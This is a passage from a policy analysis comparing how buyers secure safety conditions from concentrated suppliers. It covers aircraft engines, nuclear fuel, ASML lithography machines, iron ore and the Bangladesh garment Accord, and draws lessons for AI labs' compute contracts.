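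Safety rules contributed to this shortage. In 2023 RTX disclosed that contaminated metal powder could cause cracks in some of the engine's parts, and the FAA ordered inspections. RTX expected airlines to remove 600 to 700 more engines than planned, and expected its profits to fall by about $3 billion as a result. The inspections took up workshops and parts that could have gone towards new engines, but Airbus could not pay Pratt & Whitney to skip them. A lab that had negotiated a similar safety condition with its chip supplier might have agreed to drop the condition to get its chips sooner.

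How well certification works depends on the authority behind it. The FAA left much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. It did not fully understand a flight-control system that was later linked to two crashes, in which 346 people died.

Public authorities can also change a supplier's commercial terms. After an EU competition case against Pratt & Whitney Canada, the airlines' trade association began seeking easier access to reconditioned parts for jet engines too, according to *Nach EU-Einigung mit "Pratt & Whitney" fordert IATA freien Zugang zu Triebwerksteilen*.

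### Nuclear fuel and reactors

In nuclear trade, suppliers' governments restrict what buyers may do with the product, so the conditions resemble terms imposed by suppliers. Russia's Rosatom, Urenco, France's Orano and China's CNNC do nearly all the world's uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the type of uranium that reactors need. About half a dozen companies export reactors. The buyers are electricity companies in around 30 countries, often backed by a government. They usually buy enrichment under multi-year contracts, and reactors through tenders or agreements between governments.

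The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Supplier governments can add their own conditions. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, for instance, the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel.

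In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier governments responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They needed to coordinate because a country that insisted on strict safeguards could lose the sale to one that did not, just as AMD could replace chips that Nvidia withheld. Since 1992 the group has expected most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just on what they import. Chip companies that made a similar agreement would have to consider competition law, which is not a concern for governments.

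Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can still set aside its rules for political and commercial reasons. In 2008 they exempted India from the requirement to place all its nuclear facilities under international safeguards. The United States had urged them to do so because it wanted closer relations and nuclear trade with India.

A Czech tender for reactors at Dukovany illustrates bargaining under these rules. In early 2024 the government asked for binding offers on up to four reactors instead of one, and said the larger order could cut the price of each by as much as a quarter. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power beat France's EDF and in June 2025 signed a contract for two, at about 200 billion koruna (roughly $9 billion) each. Outsiders can't tell how much the larger order saved.

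Westinghouse, an American company that had dropped out of contention, claimed that KHNP's design used Westinghouse technology and that KHNP could not export the design without American consent. The companies settled in January 2025. Korean newspapers later reported that for each reactor exported, the Korean side would pay Westinghouse $175 million in licence fees and buy $650 million of goods and services from it. That $825 million total is about 9 per cent of the price of a Dukovany reactor, although most of it pays for goods and services the builder needs anyway. Westinghouse had used a rule meant to prevent the spread of weapons to get money from a competitor, and a cloud provider that trains its own models could misuse a vague safety clause in a similar way.

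Preventing accidents is the job of national regulators, not of safeguards. Many countries also make the plant's operator liable for nearly all damage, so the reactor's builder pays little or nothing. An American operator must carry $500 million of insurance for each site, and all operators share the cost of larger accidents up to a total of about $16 billion. The operators therefore have a financial reason to care about each other's safety. Their mutual insurer considers ratings from an industry inspection body when it sets premiums. A similar liability rule for AI would give labs a stronger reason to pay for safety terms, because they would bear more of the cost of any harm.

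### Chip-making machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Nearly all of the machines go to TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron, which negotiate orders individually and well before delivery. The newest version costs about €350 million. A TSMC executive said in 2024 that he disliked the price, and the company has continued to rely on the previous version, which suggests that even a monopolist's customer may be able to delay a purchase.

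ASML's customers got new chipmaking machines sooner by helping to pay for their development. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23 per cent of ASML for about €3.85 billion and to contribute €1.38 billion to its research over five years. Each signed its own agreement with ASML, and the shares normally carried no votes. Any chipmaker could buy the resulting machines, including those that had not contributed to the research.

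Intel promised €829 million for research, or 60 per cent of the total. But Samsung and TSMC were the first to make chips in volume with the new machines, in 2018 and 2019, and Intel followed only in 2023. Intel still profited from its ASML shares, which rose greatly in value. Part of the research money was for machines to handle larger silicon wafers, a project ASML put on hold in 2013.

Shares can therefore offset some of a customer's cost of funding something its competitors will also use. If a chip designer could sell a security feature to many other companies, labs that had financed the feature in return for shares in the designer would get part of the profit. This would work less well for a location check, which few customers would pay for. Most current arrangements in AI are the reverse, with suppliers buying shares in the labs.

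None of the known terms of the ASML investment restricted what customers could do with their chips. The main outside restriction is on where the machines can go. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed ASML to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. ASML has to design its machines to be safe for their operators, but this has little to do with harm from the chips.

### Iron ore

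China bought 1,244 million of the 1,708 million tonnes of iron ore traded internationally in 2025, according to the Australian government's *Resources and Energy Quarterly* (DISR, 2026). The biggest miners are Rio Tinto, BHP and Fortescue in Australia and Vale in Brazil, which together produced or shipped about 1,150 million tonnes. If they exported all of it, Rio Tinto had about 19 per cent of world trade, BHP 17, Fortescue 12 and Vale 20. The HHI for sellers would then be roughly 1,200 to 1,600, compared with more than 7,000 for AI accelerators.

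The buying side is much more concentrated, because in 2022 the Chinese government set up China Mineral Resources Group (CMRG) to negotiate for the country's steel mills. DISR says CMRG covers close to 80 per cent of the mills, while MiningMX's *China's state buyer could cost Australian miners $8bn, says Goldman Sachs* (2026) puts the share at more than half.

Iron ore miners and steelmakers used to agree a benchmark price once a year. Australian Mining Review's *Who controls the iron ore market?* (2026) reports that talks failed in 2009 and that by 2010 the big miners were moving to shorter-term prices, often linked to a market index. Many mills still sign annual contracts for volumes and delivery schedules. Mining Weekly's *Anglo strikes year-long iron-ore deal with China's State buyer* (2026) reports that the South African miner Kumba's latest deal with CMRG, China's state buyer, runs for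 12 months. A buyer with one-year contracts can threaten to leave every year, whereas Anthropic has committed itself to some suppliers until the 2030s.

#### The dispute with BHP

In September 2025, during talks over BHP's 2026 contract, CMRG told mills to stop buying Jimblebar fines, a BHP product. It extended the ban to a second product in November and a third in March, then lifted the bans in April 2026. Kumar (2026), in *BHP beats iron ore estimates, resolves China dispute*, reports that output at Jimblebar nearly halved in the March quarter, to 10.9 million tonnes. BHP made up for this elsewhere, and its total output in Western Australia rose to 69.8 million tonnes, from 67.8 million a year earlier. UBS analysts estimated that BHP had to accept $2 to $3 a tonne less for the restricted products (Peel, 2026, *Steady As She Goes For BHP*).

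The bans also hurt Chinese mills. They reduced the ore available for immediate purchase and pushed up its price, even though stocks at Chinese ports reached a record, according to The Standard's *China frees domestic mills to buy BHP iron ore products, sources say*. An increase of just $1 a tonne on all of China's imports would have cost the mills about $700 million over seven months.

BHP announced only that it had "concluded iron ore sales contract negotiations" with CMRG. MiningMX reports that Goldman Sachs estimates the resulting discount at about 2.7 per cent, and Rio Tinto's discount, from a later deal, at 2.1 per cent. BHP's average price in the year to June 2026 was $84.56 a tonne, so a 2.7 per cent discount is worth about $2.30 a tonne. If the discount applied to all 291 million tonnes of BHP's Western Australian output, it would save buyers roughly $670 million a year, about what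 the bans would have cost the mills in the example.

A price cut of 2 or 3 per cent is small for a buyer with this much of the market and a government behind it, and is close to the discount American drugstore chains got on off-patent antibiotics. CMRG may have won more on other terms. According to SteelOrbis' *Çin tarafların uzun vadeli anlaşmaya varmasının ardından BHP'nin demir cevheri kullanımına yönelik*, BHP agreed to use Chinese price indices for the first time, and the share of sales in yuan may rise from 30 to 50 per cent, although neither company has confirmed that. DISR thinks CMRG's changes to pricing could lower the benchmark, which would affect far more ore than the discounts do.

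Growing supply has strengthened CMRG's position. Rio Tinto's iron ore chief, Matthew Holcz, acknowledged that the added supply had shifted leverage away from producers, according to SteelOrbis' *CMRG asks Chinese steel mills to suspend Rio Tinto iron ore negotiations* (2026). The new Simandou mine in Guinea should add as much as 120 million tonnes a year by 2030. The Straits Times' *Australia calls out China iron ore trade 'manipulation'* reports Fortescue's statement in October 2026 that its unfinished talks with CMRG had cut its sales by 3.9 million tonnes. Fortescue still had no deal in mid-November, when the iron ore price fell below $90 a tonne.

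Rio Tinto's largest shareholder is Chinalco, a Chinese state company, but this gave it little protection. CMRG still told some mills in August to suspend talks with Rio Tinto. Baowu, a Chinese steelmaker, is now considering a stake of 15 to 25 per cent in BHP's Jimblebar mine, according to SteelOrbis' *Baowu considers minority stake in BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine*.

CMRG's reported demands were about price, indices and payment, not safety. After the dam at Vale's Brumadinho mine collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people, investors led the pressure for reform. A group including the Church of England's pension fund asked hundreds of mining companies to disclose the state of their dams, and investors, the industry and the United Nations published a common standard in 2020. Steel mills had little commercial reason to ask for such measures, because a mine's safety does not affect the quality of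 its ore.

### Garment factories in Bangladesh

Clothing brands had no better commercial reason to care about the buildings where Bangladeshi workers sewed their clothes. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, dozens of brands and two international trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding five-year agreement.

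More than 200 brands eventually joined the Accord, which covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers, roughly half of the country's garment workforce. Independent engineers inspected each factory and published their findings. A factory that refused to make repairs lost its business with every brand in the Accord, so it could not replace one signatory with another.

In return, the brands agreed to keep their orders in Bangladesh at about the same level for at least two years, under certain conditions, and to make sure factories could afford the repairs. This eased the hold-up problem for factory owners who had to pay for fire doors and stronger columns. Each brand also paid up to $500,000 a year for the inspections, depending on how much it bought.

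By 2018, factories had repaired about 85 per cent of the hazards that engineers found in the first inspections. This figure comes from the Accord itself and measures repairs, not lives saved. But the Accord's inspection reports were public, and the unions had strong reason to object if reported repairs had not been made.

The unions could also enforce the brands' side of the agreement. In 2016 they took two brands to arbitration in The Hague, alleging that the brands had not made suppliers repair their factories or helped pay for the repairs. Both brands settled. One paid $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

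The clothing factories were weak sellers because there were thousands of them, many made similar clothes, and a brand could move an order to another factory or country. Their owners still resisted, because they and the government wanted local control. In 2020 a new organisation run by brands, unions and factory owners took over the inspections.

The garment brands' arrangement resembles a group boycott, but no competition authority seems to have challenged it. The brands' purpose was unusually clear, and they continued to compete on prices and orders. AI labs could not assume that authorities would also tolerate a boycott of Nvidia, which, unlike a garment factory, can afford to sue.

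### The markets side by side

| | AI compute | Aircraft engines | Nuclear trade | Chip-making machines | Iron ore | Bangladeshi garments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | very little | little before 2028 | limited | little for the newest machines | growing | plenty |
| Suppliers that compete with buyers | several large clouds | no | some, such as EDF, run reactors, but mostly in their own countries | no | no | rarely |
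| Supplier finance | large loans and shareholdings | discounts and leases | often government loans | customers financed the supplier | uncommon; buyers invest in mines | uncommon; brands helped with repairs |
| Speed of product change | a new chip generation about every year | decades between engine types | decades | several years | almost none | slow for buildings |
| Ease of checking compliance | easy for attestation, hard for dangerous use | good, with tests and records for critical parts | good for declared material, poor for hidden sites | easy to see where a machine is | easy for ore quality | good, through building inspections |
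| Who bears the harm | the public, and the lab if someone steals its weights | passengers and crew | the public, including in other countries | mostly people affected by how others use the chips | mine workers and nearby communities | garment workers |
| Regulator, insurer or liability rule | export rules and early laws on reporting | certification, insurers and liability | safeguards, national regulators, insurance and operator liability | export licences and workplace rules | mine regulators and liability | weak state inspection; arbitration under the Accord |

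### Which differences matter most

The financial ties between labs and their suppliers are unusual, but they explain little about where safety conditions come from. Russia agreed to lend Hungary up to €10 billion for two reactors, which are still subject to safeguards and a national regulator. Competition between suppliers and their customers cannot be the main explanation either. Neither engine makers nor iron ore miners compete with their customers, yet the engine market has strict safety conditions and the ore market has almost none between buyer and seller.

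The last two rows of the table explain more than the others. In the markets for engines and nuclear power, an accident could kill many people outside the contract, and a public authority can block the sale or shut down the equipment. Buyers and sellers bargain over price and delivery, but they can't agree to waive the authority's safety requirements. Much of the possible harm from AI compute would also fall on people outside the contract, but apart from export controls, few rules let an authority stop a supplier from renting chips to a developer with poor safety practices.

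Spare capacity matters most when there is no such authority. A clothing brand could move its orders and CMRG could rely on growing supply from elsewhere, while Airbus had to wait for engines. Labs also have to wait for delivery, but unlike Airbus they have no safety regulator. If an AI supplier's machines had a serious security flaw, the labs would have to decide for themselves whether to give up capacity while the supplier fixed it, and each would fear that the others would keep using the machines.

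Regulators could copy the rules for engines only in part, because AI chips change quickly. Certifying a new engine type takes years. If certifying a new chip took three years and designers released a generation every year, the newest certified chip would be about three generations behind the latest. Labs would press for exemptions, and foreign competitors might not wait. An authority would do better to certify what changes slowly, such as a data centre's physical security or a designer's procedure for signing its software.

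Differences in verification also limit the comparison with nuclear materials. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon, and it can weigh the material and seal the container. An inspector could similarly count chips or check where they are. But unlike plutonium, chips are dangerous only in some uses, so nuclear safeguards are a better model for controlling where chips are than how they are used.

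The table suggests that AI labs will find it hard to get safety terms that protect the public without an authority behind them.

### Why Bangladesh fits the argument least well

The Accord is the main counterexample to the argument that a public authority is always necessary. Bangladesh's own safety inspections were weak, but private buyers still obtained binding protection for people they did not employ.

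Spare capacity and easy checking explain part of the Accord's success. Cutting off one factory removed about 0.06 per cent of the group's 1,600 suppliers. Nvidia's chips account for just under a third of Anthropic's known commitments, so a threat to drop them would be much less believable. An engineer can also measure a cracked column without the factory owner's help, but an inspector needs access to a lab's records to find out what it is training.

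These conditions made it easy for brands to demand repairs, but they also existed before Rana Plaza, when brands mostly relied on private audits that missed the danger. The collapse made inaction damaging for companies that sell to the public. The unions then made it harder for brands to lose interest, because they represented the people at risk and could take a brand to arbitration. No row in the table covers the unions' role. Their role suggests that a safety term in a compute contract would be stronger if someone other than the lab and the supplier could enforce it, such as an independent evaluator with a right to go to arbitration. Otherwise, the lab and the supplier could quietly drop the term as soon as it became expensive.

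A lab would probably accept such an arrangement only under public pressure, and no AI accident has yet had an effect comparable to Rana Plaza's. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to pauses and investigations, but there is no public sign that it changed a compute contract.

Labs might also come closer to the Accord's conditions with suppliers other than Nvidia. Many smaller AI clouds and data-centre owners depend on a few large tenants, much as garment factories depend on the brands, and their buildings change slowly enough to inspect. Several labs could support one independent inspection of physical security at these sites, provided each lab decided for itself where to rent. Suppliers with empty halls would have good reason to cooperate. In the shortage of late 2026, though, a supplier that refused inspection could probably find another tenant.
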